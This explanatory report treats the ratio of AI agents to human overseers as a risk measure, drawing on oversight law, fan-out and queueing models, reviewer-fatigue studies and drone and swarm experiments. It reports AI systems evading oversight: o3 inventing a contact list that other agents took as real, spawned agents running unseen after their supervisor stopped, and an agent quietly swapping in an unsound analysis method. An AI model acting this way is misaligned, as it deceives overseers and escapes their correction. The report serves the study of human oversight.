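# The Ratio of AI Agents to Human Overseers as a Forecastable Risk Variable

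## What the ratio counts and what would make it a measure of risk

The agent-to-overseer ratio is the number of AI agents running at a given time divided by the number of people on duty to supervise them. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a payment system, with little or no human input between steps. An overseer is a person with the duty and the power to watch, correct or stop agents, whatever their job title. A software developer supervising five coding agents is therefore an overseer, and the ratio is five. The ratio is also five when two people on a claims desk supervise ten agents.

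People worry about the ratio because a company can add agents in an afternoon but cannot add human attention that quickly. Ian Foster (2026) argues in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that detailed supervision may be feasible for one agent but not for hundreds, so the supervisor's main problem becomes deciding where to look. If that is right, a rising ratio might warn of harm before it occurs. Whether it does depends first on what people count.

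### Counting agents and overseers

Foster separates agents from ordinary software by saying that a process executes a program while an agent pursues a goal. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the system plans a step, acts, observes the result and repeats. Foster requires persistent memory, and he excludes software that follows a policy fixed in advance, however independently it runs. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that rule-based automation and chess engines also have such loops, but they cover only agents built on large language models. Because the definitions differ, two auditors could count different numbers of agents at the same company.

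Larger differences come from the choice of numerator and denominator. An imaginary insurer has 400 employees and has configured 120 agents to handle claims. Six of the employees have the job of overseeing the agents. At a given moment during the workday, 30 of the agents are working and two of the six overseers are at their desks.

| Agents | Divided by | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 120 configured | 400 employees | 0.3 |
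| 30 running | 6 overseers employed | 5 |
| 30 running | 2 overseers on duty | 15 |
| 120 configured | 6 overseers employed | 20 |
| 120 configured | 2 overseers on duty | 60 |

Only the figure of 15 describes the situation of the two people at their desks, and it holds only for one moment. At three in the morning, with 40 agents clearing a backlog and one person on call, the ratio is 40, which a monthly average would not show.

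The popular name for the idea, the "human-agent ratio", comes from Microsoft's *2025: The year the Frontier Firm is born* (April 2025), an edition of its Work Trend Index that drew on a survey of 31,000 workers in 31 countries. Microsoft told business leaders that they need this new metric to decide how many agents a role or task needs and how many humans must guide them. It gives no number for either and calls the right balance "task-specific". According to an accompanying infographic, too few agents per person leaves capacity unused, while too many overwhelm the person's capacity for judgment, creating business risk and possibly burnout. The warning about too many agents runs somewhat against Microsoft's interest, since it sells them, but the company offers no data to support it.

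Others use the term differently. *The Human-Agent Ratio*, by the consultancy Reply, first defines it as the number of agents "actively supporting" each employee and then as the number "deployed per employee". For the insurer, the first definition gives 30 agents for 400 people and the second gives 120 for the same 400. Neither counts overseers. Reply is measuring how far a company has built AI into its work, so a company could report a low ratio even if only two people oversaw all its agents.

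"Running" is hard to define. Foster points out that an agent can hold its memory and wait for something to happen while using almost no computing power. An agent can also start further agents that outlive it. Reid and colleagues describe a case in which someone shuts down a supervising agent and the agents it had launched carry on unseen. A count of supervising agents alone would miss them. Teams of agents also complicate the count. Magentic-One, a research system, consists of five agents: one plans and coordinates, one writes code, one executes it, one handles files and one browses the web. A user who asks it a question has five agents at work but, on most sensible views, one thing to supervise.

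The headcount also does not determine how busy the overseers are. Suppose each of the insurer's 30 running agents requests one decision an hour and a decision takes two minutes. The two overseers are then occupied half the time. If each agent requests four decisions an hour, each overseer faces two hours of work every hour. The ratio is 15 in both cases, but the oversight load, which is the attention that agents require divided by the attention available, rises from 0.5 to 2.

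### What an overseer must be able to do

A person can be on duty, with the right job title, and still supervise nothing. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study for the research institute Data & Society that draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, set out four conditions for effective oversight:

- **Knowledge:** the overseer has a realistic picture of what the agent can do and how it tends to fail.
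- **Observation:** the overseer can see and interpret the agent's intermediate steps, assumptions and use of tools as well as its final output.
- **Control:** the overseer can limit the agent's tools and data, require confirmation for some actions and forbid others.
- **Timely intervention:** the overseer can pause, redirect, roll back or shut down the agent before errors compound.

Intervention depends on the other three conditions, since a pause button is of little use to someone who cannot tell what the agent has done. Passi and Singh call oversight without these conditions "nominal", and add that the people doing it risk becoming "moral crumple zones", better placed to absorb the blame for a failure than to prevent it. The definition of an overseer therefore has to include power as well as duty. Counting people who may approve an action but cannot stop one makes the ratio look safer than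 it is.

One test at the laboratory shows that a short, tidy output can need a long review. The researchers had an agent compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The accepted method is to average each fly's speeds and then average across the flies. The agent instead used one fly, for which there was plenty of data, to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the researchers at first thought the agent had succeeded. They found the error only when they went back through its steps. This was a single benchmark task in a single laboratory, so it doesn't show how common such errors are.

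European law covers much of the same ground. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while those systems are in use. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must supply the system in such a way that overseers can:

- understand its capacities and limitations and monitor its operation;
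- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without checking it enough;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse what it produces;
- interrupt it, with a stop button or a similar procedure, so that it halts in a safe state.

The article sets no limit on the number of systems per person. It requires a minimum number of people only for remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before the deployer acts on it. The law allows exceptions to this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The word "effectively" is open to interpretation, and a regulator might read some limit into it, because a person with stop buttons for 500 systems is hardly overseeing them in any ordinary sense.

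Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, postponed it, partly because the technical standards were late. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems already in use on those dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Many of the agents now used in offices, such as coding agents, probably fall outside the high-risk categories.

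The statute and the four conditions agree on most points. Passi and Singh go further on resources. They want organisations to assign oversight only along with the time, training, staffing and authority to carry it out. The ratio affects how much time an overseer has for each agent. An overseer can set permissions once for a hundred identical agents, and what the overseer learns about one applies to the rest. But observation and timely intervention take time for each agent, so each gets less of both as the number rises. If the hundred agents do different jobs, the overseer also knows less about each one. Supervision is meaningful when the overseer meets all four conditions for every agent they oversee, and a ratio is too high when it makes that impossible.

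For some systems, no ratio of agents to overseers is low enough to make human oversight effective. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, argue that a person can oversee a system in real time only if they understand it and can step in before the damage occurs. The electronics that control a car's fuel injection work too fast for that. A language model's changes to complex software may have effects that even the software's developers do not foresee. In such cases, one overseer per agent would do little better than one per hundred, and safety has to come from tests and preset limits. The ratio can matter only for agents that need oversight and that a person can oversee in real time.

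### How too many agents per person could cause harm

In that area, harm comes most directly from output that nobody reads. Passi and Singh recount a trial in which researchers asked Magentic-One which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. Its five agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a log of 7,230 words. Reading it at 240 words a minute takes half an hour, so an overseer who read everything could follow two such questions an hour. A person could check this answer with a list of birthplaces and a map, without reading the log. Where the method matters, as with the flies, the overseer has to read the log.

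Overseers who cannot read everything may go on approving it. Reid and colleagues use the term "oversight saturation" for the condition in which agents act faster and at greater scale than their overseers can keep up with, and review becomes a formality. They describe how automation bias leads reviewers to trust the output and stop forming their own view of the task, and how repeated requests for approval cause decision fatigue, until reviewers approve by reflex and may then disengage. Passi and Singh argue that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because long stretches of correct work make people complacent. An organisation that raises its ratio because its agents have a good record might therefore lose some of its ability to notice their mistakes.

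The longer a mistake goes undetected, the further it spreads from step to step and from agent to agent, and the more there is to repair. Reid and colleagues give an example from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. Another agent created an empty file with a matching name, which the agents then took as proof that the list was real. Four agents spent four days looking for it. Late detection only partly explains this case, because people did notice and repeatedly told the agents that the list did not exist. The failure was one of control, so a second observer would have added little until somebody stepped in and ended the search.

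The slowest route is loss of skill, because people who only approve work gradually lose the ability to judge it. Reid and colleagues therefore suggest reserving a share of the decisions for humans. A ratio that is tolerable this year may be too high for the same staff in three years, even if the agents don't change.

Reviewers can become saturated long before they miss a failure, so a clean record is weak evidence that a ratio is safe. Reid and colleagues draw these mechanisms from earlier research on human reviewers and do not say at what point saturation begins. They advise each organisation to set a maximum sustainable review load per reviewer, risk level and time period, which limits the reviews rather than the number of agents.

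### Three tests for the ratio

Reid and colleagues distinguish risk factors from failures. A risk factor is a property of a system's design or operation that makes failure more likely, but a deployment can have several and still run well. They list "agent throughput exceeding human review" as one risk factor. The agent-to-overseer ratio may be another, but it must pass three tests to qualify.

The insurer's figures for the ratio ranged from 0.3 to 60 on a single morning. A usable ratio needs a fixed rule for what counts as one agent, an hourly record of how many agents are running, and a list of the people on duty who have the power to stop them. If organisations publish only the number of agents per employee, outsiders cannot work out how many running agents there are for each person on duty who can stop them.

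Forecasting the ratio requires projecting both the number of agents and the number of overseers. Adoption surveys offer some evidence about the number of agents. The number of overseers depends on hiring, shift patterns and how many people take on oversight without a change of title. Software may also do some of the oversight. Foster expects automated supervisors to assist where human attention cannot scale, and notes that this raises the question of how a less capable supervisor can oversee a more capable system. It also complicates the count. If one person watches an automated monitor that watches a thousand agents, the ratio is a thousand or one, depending on whether the rule counts the agents or only the monitor.

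**Does it predict harm better than simpler measures?** This is the hardest of the three tests to pass, because good alternatives exist. Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations track the age of the approval queue, approvals per hour, review time per item, and how often reviewers escalate or override. They also recommend planting known errors in the work and recording what share the overseers catch, which comes close to measuring supervision itself. One possible advantage of the ratio is that a manager can calculate it from a plan before the agents arrive, whereas the other measures require work to be under way.

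The ratio also depends on how risky the work is, which any study of outcomes will have to account for. Sensible managers give each person more agents when the work is easy and reversible than when it is dangerous. The highest ratios may therefore occur in the safest deployments, and a plain comparison across organisations could make a high ratio look protective. A fair test has to compare the same kind of agent on the same kind of task, with different numbers of agents per overseer.

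## Models of how many agents one person can supervise

The oldest models of this problem come from robotics, where engineers used the term "fan-out" for the number of robots, or agents, that one person can keep working effectively. More recent models, including several from 2026 about AI agents, use queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. Both kinds start from how long an agent can work alone and how long a person needs to correct it.

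### Fan-out

Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, begin with a single robot that its operator ignores. The robot becomes less effective as time passes, perhaps because it drifts off course or stops at an obstacle. Its neglect time is how long it can run before its performance falls below an acceptable minimum. Its interaction time is how long the operator must then attend to it to get it going properly again. The operator is busy for only the second part of this cycle, so one robot takes up the following share of a person:

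attention demand = interaction time ÷ (interaction time + neglect time)

If a robot takes up a tenth of a person, that person can run ten of them. Fan-out is therefore one divided by the attention demand, which simplifies to:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If an AI agent works alone for 28 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of someone's time, it uses 2 minutes in every 30, or 6.7% of one person's time. Its fan-out is 28 ÷ 2 + 1 = 15, so a person supervising 15 such agents goes from one to the next all day without a pause.

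Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, found that neglect time was hard to measure. They had placed simulated robots at random points in a maze and timed how long each ran before it stopped, but the results were much longer than the times they saw in actual use. Users noticed dead ends early and turned the robots around. They also set short goals because they did not trust the robots with long ones. Olsen and Wood therefore switched to activity time, which runs from a user's command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command:

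fan-out = activity time ÷ interaction time

The two formulas differ by at most one robot. Activity time is the neglect time plus any part of the interaction during which the robot is working. A car moves almost all the time its driver is steering, so its activity time is barely longer than its interaction time and its fan-out is about one. If a robot works throughout the interaction, both formulas give the same answer. If it stands still, as the agent in the example might, the second formula gives 14 instead of 15, because one of the 15 is always stopped for attention.

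Activity time depends on the user as well as the machine. If a developer checks a coding agent every five minutes and gives it new instructions each time, its activity time is about five minutes, even if it could have run for thirty. Fan-out can therefore rise or fall with the user's trust in the agent, even when the agent itself doesn't change.

Interaction time is also more complicated than it looks. Olsen and Wood divide it into four parts:

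1. monitoring the robots and choosing which one needs attention next;
2. switching context, which means recalling that robot's goals and problems;
3. solving the problem and planning what the robot should do;
4. expressing the command through the controls.

The first part grows with the number of robots, because there are more to check, and the second grows as the robots get into more varied situations. Olsen and Goodrich add that the operator has to remember the state of every robot, and that working memory is limited. Fan-out therefore cannot be a fixed property of the robot, because a larger fleet lengthens the interaction time used to calculate fan-out. If each additional agent added six seconds to every two-minute interaction, the fan-out in the example would fall from 15 to about 10. Tests on people with simulated robots broadly supported the formula, though it fitted poorly when fan-out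 was close to one.

Running longer without human attention does not always help. Olsen and Goodrich point out that an engineer can lengthen a robot's neglect time by slowing it down, but the robot then gets less done. They also imagine a robot that runs for a long time but accepts instructions only in formal logic, so writing them uses up the time saved. With AI agents, review could have the same effect. An agent that works alone for four hours and then needs an hour of review has a fan-out of 5, one third the fan-out of the agent that interrupts every half hour.

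### Time spent waiting for attention

A perfect operator could achieve a fan-out of 15. Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, list the assumptions behind it: vehicles ask for help one at a time and get it immediately, the operator is never idle while a vehicle needs help, and the operator always attends to the right vehicle. They conclude that these assumptions cannot hold, because people can solve only one complex problem at a time.

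Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add the time that a vehicle spends waiting. It may wait while the operator works out what to do about it, while the operator is busy with another vehicle, or because the operator has not noticed that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell count the wait during the interaction as part of interaction time and add the other two:

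fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + queueing time + time lost to unawareness) + 1

If the agent in the example waits three minutes on average before anyone attends to it, its fan-out falls from 15 to 28 ÷ 5 + 1 = 6.6.

Cummings and Mitchell measured these waits by having 12 people each supervise four simulated drones. Waits averaged 35 seconds in the queue, 82 seconds during the interaction, and 264 seconds when caused by lost awareness. Lost awareness accounted for 63% of all waiting in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones. Including the waits cut the estimated capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the software that helped the operator. The smallest cut came with the most automated version, which armed and fired weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Users of another version, which highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested schedule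 changes, became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones. The percentages are rough because only three people used each version, but in every version the longest waits occurred because the operator hadn't noticed the drone.

The revised formula has two weaknesses as a planning tool. It adds the vehicle's waiting time to the operator's working time, although a vehicle waiting in a queue takes up no one's attention. Cummings and Mitchell accept that it gives a cautious upper limit, not an exact number. The waits also depend on the number of vehicles, so a planner would have to know the fleet's size and measure its delays before calculating how large it should be. Queueing theory can predict the queue delays from other quantities, but not the delays from lost awareness.

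### The load formula and the queue

A manager can calculate the oversight load from the rate of escalations, meaning requests or alerts that go to a person for a decision, and the review time, which is how long the person needs to understand and decide each one:

oversight load = agents × escalations per agent per minute × review minutes ÷ overseers

For one overseer and ten of the agents in the example, the load is 10 × 1/30 × 2 ÷ 1 = 0.67. With fifteen agents the load is 1, which matches the fan-out. Earlier research found that operators perform worse above a load of 0.7, which corresponds to between ten and eleven agents.

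Nobody can run such a desk at a load of 1, because requests do not arrive in turn. Some come while the overseer is busy, and time that passes without requests cannot be saved for later. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard result of queueing theory to people who review AI output:

mean wait = load ÷ (1 − load) × variability factor × mean review time

The variability factor is 1 if requests arrive at random and review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. With two-minute reviews and a single queue, the mean wait before a review begins is then 4.7 minutes at 70% load, 18 minutes at 90% and 38 minutes at 95%. The wait is 4 minutes with ten agents, 8 with twelve, 13 with thirteen and 28 with fourteen. Raising the ratio by 40%, from ten agents to fourteen, therefore makes the wait seven times as long. A manager who added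 agents one at a time and saw little change at first might not expect the last two to increase the wait from 8 minutes to 28.

Every term in the load formula can be wrong. If all reviews took exactly two minutes, the variability factor would be a half and the waits would halve. Bartolucci and Vivo expect times to vary more with AI, because most outputs pass after a short check while a few contain errors that slip through and need long repairs later. In their illustration, a review takes half an hour and 15% of outputs return for repair, which brings the average human time per task to 0.85 hours. About two fifths of that time goes on repairs, so a company that timed only its reviews would badly underestimate its load.

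The rate of escalation can also change. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) simulates software teams of people and agents. In the simulation, escalations rise as agents complete more work and as the project accumulates technical debt, the shortcuts and poor design that make later changes harder. An agent that works twice as fast would therefore escalate about twice as often, doubling the overseer's load with no change in the agent-to-overseer ratio.

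The longest acceptable wait for an overseer depends on the action. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) proposes a system of controls for agents in regulated work. It compares the expected wait with the time someone has to undo the action before the cost of undoing it starts to grow. If the wait is longer, Besanson argues, oversight has failed even though a person is nominally in the loop. Under the proposal, the system must refuse any action that no overseer reaches in time. In one example, an agent's order of €50,000 or more does not go ahead unless an overseer approves it within ten minutes.

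The mean wait is too lenient a test of such a deadline. In the single-queue example, ten agents produce a mean wait of only four minutes, but about 19% of requests take more than ten minutes to be decided. With twelve agents, about 37% do. Automatic refusal makes these delays safe, but it also blocks requests that a person might have approved, which gives managers a reason to loosen the rule for what agents must escalate. Besanson proposes setting the escalation rule and the number of staff together.

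### Fixed fleets, pooled overseers and requests that arrive together

The single-queue formula applies when requests keep coming however long the queue is. That is a reasonable approximation if agents carry on with other work while they wait. If an agent stops until it gets an answer, it cannot send another request, which limits the queue. The textbook model for this case was developed for mechanics who repair a fixed number of machines. Under it, a person with 15 of the agents in the example is busy 85% of the time, requests wait about five minutes, and three agents are stopped on average. With 20 agents, the wait is 11 minutes and more than six are stopped, so the five extra agents add fewer than two working ones. Too high a ratio then results mostly in idle agents, which a company will notice sooner than poor supervision.

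Overseers can also share a queue, with each request going to whoever is free. The table shows mean waits in minutes, assuming random arrivals and two-minute reviews.

| Load | Agents per overseer | One overseer | Three sharing a queue | Ten sharing a queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10.5 | 4.7 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| 90% | 13.5 | 18 | 5.4 | 1.3 |
| 95% | 14.25 | 38 | 12 | 3.3 |

The ratio is the same across each row, but the wait with one overseer is more than ten times the wait with ten. Two companies could report the same ratio of 13.5 and differ this much in how quickly a person responds. Other things being equal, the safe ratio is therefore lower for a small team than for a large one.

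Pooling overseers lets each one handle a higher workload before waits rise steeply, but it doesn't prevent that rise. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) compares teams of 6, 10 and 15 doctors who answer patients online. At all three team sizes, the chance that a patient has to wait stays fairly low until the doctors are busy about 80% of the time, then climbs sharply. Pooling also requires overseers who can replace one another. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026), for instance, models the people who take over tasks from an AI system as a uniform pool of experts. If the agents do different kinds of work, an overseer who takes requests from all of them will know less about each and need longer to get oriented. Nehme and Cummings note that switching between different vehicles and tasks takes time in this way. The longer reviews would offset some of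 the gain shown in the table.

In aviation, "m:N operations" means several pilots sharing a larger number of aircraft. At NASA, Saephan and Sadler (2025), in *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*, modelled the simplest case, in which one remote pilot handles between 4 and 12 air taxis. The aircraft fly between San Jose and San Francisco, and the pilot has to call air traffic control at fixed points on the route. In an earlier experiment with pilots, each call took about 14 seconds. Saephan and Sadler simulated 1,000 half-hours for each number of aircraft and put the resulting call rates into the single-queue formulas. For several pilots, they refer to the shared-queue model.

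| Aircraft | Share of time on calls | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28% | 6 seconds |
| 8 | 55% | 17 seconds |
| 10 | 68% | 30 seconds |
| 12 | 80% | 56 seconds |

The time spent on calls rises linearly, while the wait grows at an increasing rate. In one run with 12 aircraft, the pilot talked for eleven and a half minutes without a break. These are best-case figures, since the simulated pilot switches between aircraft instantly and has no duties except the radio. Saephan and Sadler also cite a NASA working group on such operations, which suggested that workload depends on the number of exceptions that need a person, not on the number of aircraft. This is consistent with the load formula, in which the number of agents affects the load only through the requests they produce.

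The simulation also shows why a pilot's average load can be a poor guide to queue length. In the nine example runs that Saephan and Sadler plotted, the longest queues for a given number of aircraft tended to form in the run where the pilot was least busy overall. Calls in those runs came in dense bursts separated by idle stretches. Nine runs is a small sample, but calls that arrive close together have to wait even if the pilot is idle at other times. Bartolucci and Vivo note that a planner can allow for irregular arrivals by increasing the variability factor.

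No such adjustment accounts for several agents getting stuck for the same reason. If a login service fails and ten agents all ask for help in the same minute, the last of them waits 18 minutes, even though the supervisor's load over that half hour is only 67%. Waymo's remote staff received a surge of this kind from its robotaxis when a power cut hit San Francisco in December 2025. Agents that are built on the same model and connected to the same services are likely to get stuck together, so an organisation has to staff for surges as well as the average load.

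### Reviewers who hurry or tire

The queueing models considered so far give every request a proper review, however late. In practice people under pressure may review less. Bartolucci and Vivo show that this can be a rational choice. Their reviewer glances at each AI output, estimates the risk of an error and checks it only if the risk exceeds a threshold:

threshold = cost of reviewer time ÷ (effectiveness of review × loss from a missed error)

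When a queue builds up, each minute spent reviewing one output delays all the others, so the risk of error at which an output is worth checking rises. In one example, risky outputs become more common while the number of tasks stays the same. The extra checking lengthens the queue, and the threshold rises from an 11% risk of error to 33%. Outputs with a 25% chance of being wrong then pass without a check, although they were checked when they were rarer.

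If reviewers respond by skipping or shortening reviews, waiting time is a poor measure of overload, because the queue stays down and a manager who watches only the queue may think the team is coping. Reid and colleagues recommend tracking review time per item and the share of planted errors that reviewers catch, which would be more likely to reveal the change.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models reviewers who tire. The idea comes from *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026), in which the simulated accuracy of a human expert depends on how many items the expert has already handled. Turan applies it to a person who approves the actions of a coding agent, with this formula for the chance that the person judges a dangerous action correctly:

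reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, reviews so far − capacity))

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews. Reliability then drops by two percentage points with each review, reaching 80% at the 35th, 50% at the 50th, and a floor of 20% at the 65th.

Turan tested the consequences on 125 actions, 83 of which he had labelled as dangerous or in need of approval. An automated guard gives each action a risk score, lets those below a threshold run and escalates the rest. A dangerous action gets through if the guard lets it run or the tired reviewer approves it. With a capacity of 25, escalating everything lets through 57% of the dangerous actions. The best policy at that capacity escalates 64% of all actions and lets through 42% of the dangerous ones. With a capacity of 10, escalating everything lets through 69% and the best policy lets through 56%. With a capacity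 of 50, these figures fall to 39% and 22%.

Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it. He says that the result follows directly from this assumption, and he calls for a study to fit the curve to real reviewers. He also assumes that a fresh reviewer never errs, which is too generous, and the formula may be too harsh because it has no term for rest. If the capacity were 125 or more, the reviewer would catch everything and full escalation would be best.

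The result also requires a guard with some ability to tell safe actions from dangerous ones. If the guard chose at random, escalating everything would be best even with a tired reviewer, because the reviewer would still catch one dangerous action in five and nobody would catch those that ran without review. Reducing escalations makes a system safer only if the guard removes mostly harmless ones.

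If reviewers tire in roughly this way, they tire sooner when they supervise more agents. Ten of the agents in the earlier example together send 20 requests an hour. The performance of a reviewer with Turan's capacity of 25 would begin to decline after an hour and a quarter and reach its floor after three and a quarter hours. With five agents, these points would come after two and a half and six and a half hours. The queueing formula would not predict this decline, because the load with ten agents is only 67% throughout. These times are illustrations, because nobody has established a real reviewer's capacity or how quickly a break restores it.

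### Failures that raise no request

All these models assume that something brings problems to the overseer's attention. An agent that makes a mistake and carries on adds nothing to the calculated load. Taken literally, the formula gives an agent that never asks for help a load of zero and an unlimited fan-out, whether the agent never fails or never notices that it has failed. A company could halve its measured load by telling its agents to ask for help less often, even if more mistakes then went unnoticed.

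Some designs let the machine make that choice. *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction* (2018) models robots that decide whether to join the queue for an operator or try to recover alone. This keeps the queue from growing without limit but allows some failures that the operator might have prevented. The policy works well only if the robot can judge how likely it is to fail. The fruit-fly analysis that Passi and Singh describe is a harder case, because nothing in the agent's answer suggested a problem. The waits that Cummings and Mitchell attribute to lost awareness come closest to measuring such failures, but their drones were in visible trouble.

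Overseers can find silent failures only by checking agents' work without being asked, and the load formula leaves out the time this takes. In the example, an overseer with five agents has 40 minutes an hour left after answering requests, or eight minutes per agent. With ten agents, this falls to two minutes each, and with fourteen, to 17 seconds. Unprompted inspection therefore disappears well before the load reaches 1. Even ample time may not be enough. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They ran tests and inspected outputs but missed silent defects, and they remained as confident as ever.

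## Experiments with operators of drones, missiles and robots

The models above predict how many machines one person can supervise. Since the early 2000s, researchers have also studied this in experiments, mostly for armed forces that wanted one operator to do the work of a crew. The results range from one or two vehicles per person to about a hundred.

### Missiles in flight and the 70% threshold

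One of the experiments behind the 70% threshold used the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that an operator can redirect in flight. Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain (2007) had 42 US Navy personnel monitor 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles. The participants had to reassign missiles to urgent new targets while doing secondary tasks of varying difficulty. With 16 missiles, they did significantly worse on three objective measures of performance and were less aware of the situation. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007) reviewed this and similar studies in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* and concluded that one operator could control up to 12 of these missiles. They stressed that the missiles flew and navigated themselves, so the operator only had to choose targets.

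Cummings and Guerlain saw a parallel in air traffic control, where controllers who managed 17 aircraft did worse than those who managed 10 or 11. The jobs differ in many ways, so the similar numbers may be partly a coincidence. Their finding about utilisation, the share of working time an operator spends on tasks, is easier to apply elsewhere. Performance dropped significantly when utilisation passed 70%, and they suggested planners could use this threshold to decide how many operators a system needs.

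Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in support of the threshold, but they call utilisation a gross measure because it does not distinguish between kinds of work. They also note that operators with too little to do can lose awareness through boredom and complacency. An overseer at 30% utilisation may therefore still be watching poorly.

The effect of the number of missiles is less certain than the Navy experiment suggests. In *Measuring the effectiveness of a "decision matrix" for missile retargeting decisions*, Jones and Guerlain (2004) gave 42 University of Virginia students the same loads used in the Navy experiment, 8, 12 and 16 missiles. They confirmed that the decision matrix, an aid for choosing between options, was useful, but did not confirm earlier estimates of how missile load affects performance. Students may behave differently from Navy personnel, and the aid may have changed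 the task. Sixteen missiles is therefore not a reliable threshold for a drop in performance, even for this one job.

### Operators who misjudge a robot

In experiments reported in *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) compared the two most common fan-out equations with the number of robots that people actually managed, and both equations predicted too many. The team, including Michael Goodrich, who helped devise the original equation, traced the error to neglect time, which mixes up what a robot can do with what its operator believes it can do. Their model separates how long a robot can run by itself from how long its operator thinks it can. In this model, the robot's ability sets an upper limit on fan-out, and the less accurate the operator's estimate, the further actual fan-out falls below that limit.

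The earlier example of an agent with a potential fan-out of 15 shows how this could happen. An overseer who distrusts the agent and checks it after 13 minutes instead of 28 spends 2 minutes in every 15 on it, which halves the fan-out to 7.5. An overseer who trusts it too much and returns after 43 minutes could in theory cover 22 such agents, which is the figure the old formula would give. But each agent would stand idle for 15 minutes of every cycle, so only about 14 would be working at any moment.

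*Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) repeated the comparison in a new setting, where the environment and the robots' behaviour were more uncertain. The new model was again more accurate. After correction for measurement error, its predictions also stayed within an upper limit, which the older models lack.

Measuring how long AI agents can work alone therefore gives forecasters the highest ratio that might be workable, and the ratio people achieve will be lower. A better agent raises the limit at once, but overseers benefit only after they learn how far to trust it. In *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, Perkins (2025) similarly concluded from three experiments that the number of robots a person can handle depends on how well the person's attention matches the robots' abilities, not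 on autonomy alone. Perkins also studied commands to whole groups, which let one person handle many more robots but give the person a more limited view of each robot and less control over it.

### A hundred vehicles and one commander

The largest test of group commands took place in November 2021 at Fort Campbell, a US Army base with a mock town for urban training. It was the final field exercise of OFFSET, a programme on robot swarms run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes one competing team, whose single commander sent drones and ground robots through the town to gather intelligence, disable hazards and find a high-value target. Printed tags stood in for people, explosives and clues. On the main days, the team had 81 to 93 real vehicles ready and added 30 to 125 simulated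 ones. The commander wore a virtual reality headset in a nearby building and could not see the real vehicles.

The two people who took turns as commander had helped develop the system and used it for three to eight hours a week, so they were about as well prepared as any operator could be.

They rarely steered individual vehicles. Before each mission, the team prepared a plan in phases, and the commander started each phase with a signal. To respond to something new, the commander chose a tactic, such as surveying a building, and software picked suitable vehicles nearby. The vehicles planned their own routes, tried to resolve blockages themselves and flew back when they had finished. The commander could also name particular vehicles for a tactic, but this took longer.

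Safety spotters watched the vehicles in the field, crew members changed the drones' batteries, and a team leader relayed information and instructions. A ratio of 100 to 1 counts only the commander as an overseer. If the spotters could stop a vehicle, they were overseers too, and the ratio was lower.

Adams and colleagues estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and noise. They counted estimates of 60 or more on a 0–100 scale as overload. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 were in overload. They report this as 3.2%, which is 377 divided by the 11,804 estimates not in overload; as a share of all usable estimates, it is 3.1%. Yet in their abstract they write that the commander "frequently" crossed the overload threshold.

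Both descriptions can be true because one concerns the total time in overload and the other concerns how often it occurred. Overload took up about half an hour of the roughly 17 hours of readings. That half hour was spread over eight of the twelve measured shifts, often in short bursts, so a commander might cross the overload threshold many times without staying above it for long.

The bursts were also concentrated in difficult periods. During the first 35 minutes on 16 November, while important visitors were watching, the team launched everything at once and kept as many vehicles moving as it could. In that period, 16% of the readings were in overload, compared with about 5% afterwards and an average of 3% over the whole exercise.

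The number of vehicles does not explain the differences between shifts, as this selection shows:

| Shift | Vehicles | Readings in overload |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November, 15:00 | 26 simulated | 9.5% |
| 11 November, 16:30 | 26 simulated | 0% |
| 13 November | 74 real, 20 simulated | 2.2% |
| 14 November | 93 real, plus simulated ones | 0.5% |
| 16 November | 91 real, later also 30 simulated | 7.7% |
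| 17 November, 14:00 | 31 real | 0% |
| 18 November, 10:00 | 27 real | 2.3% |

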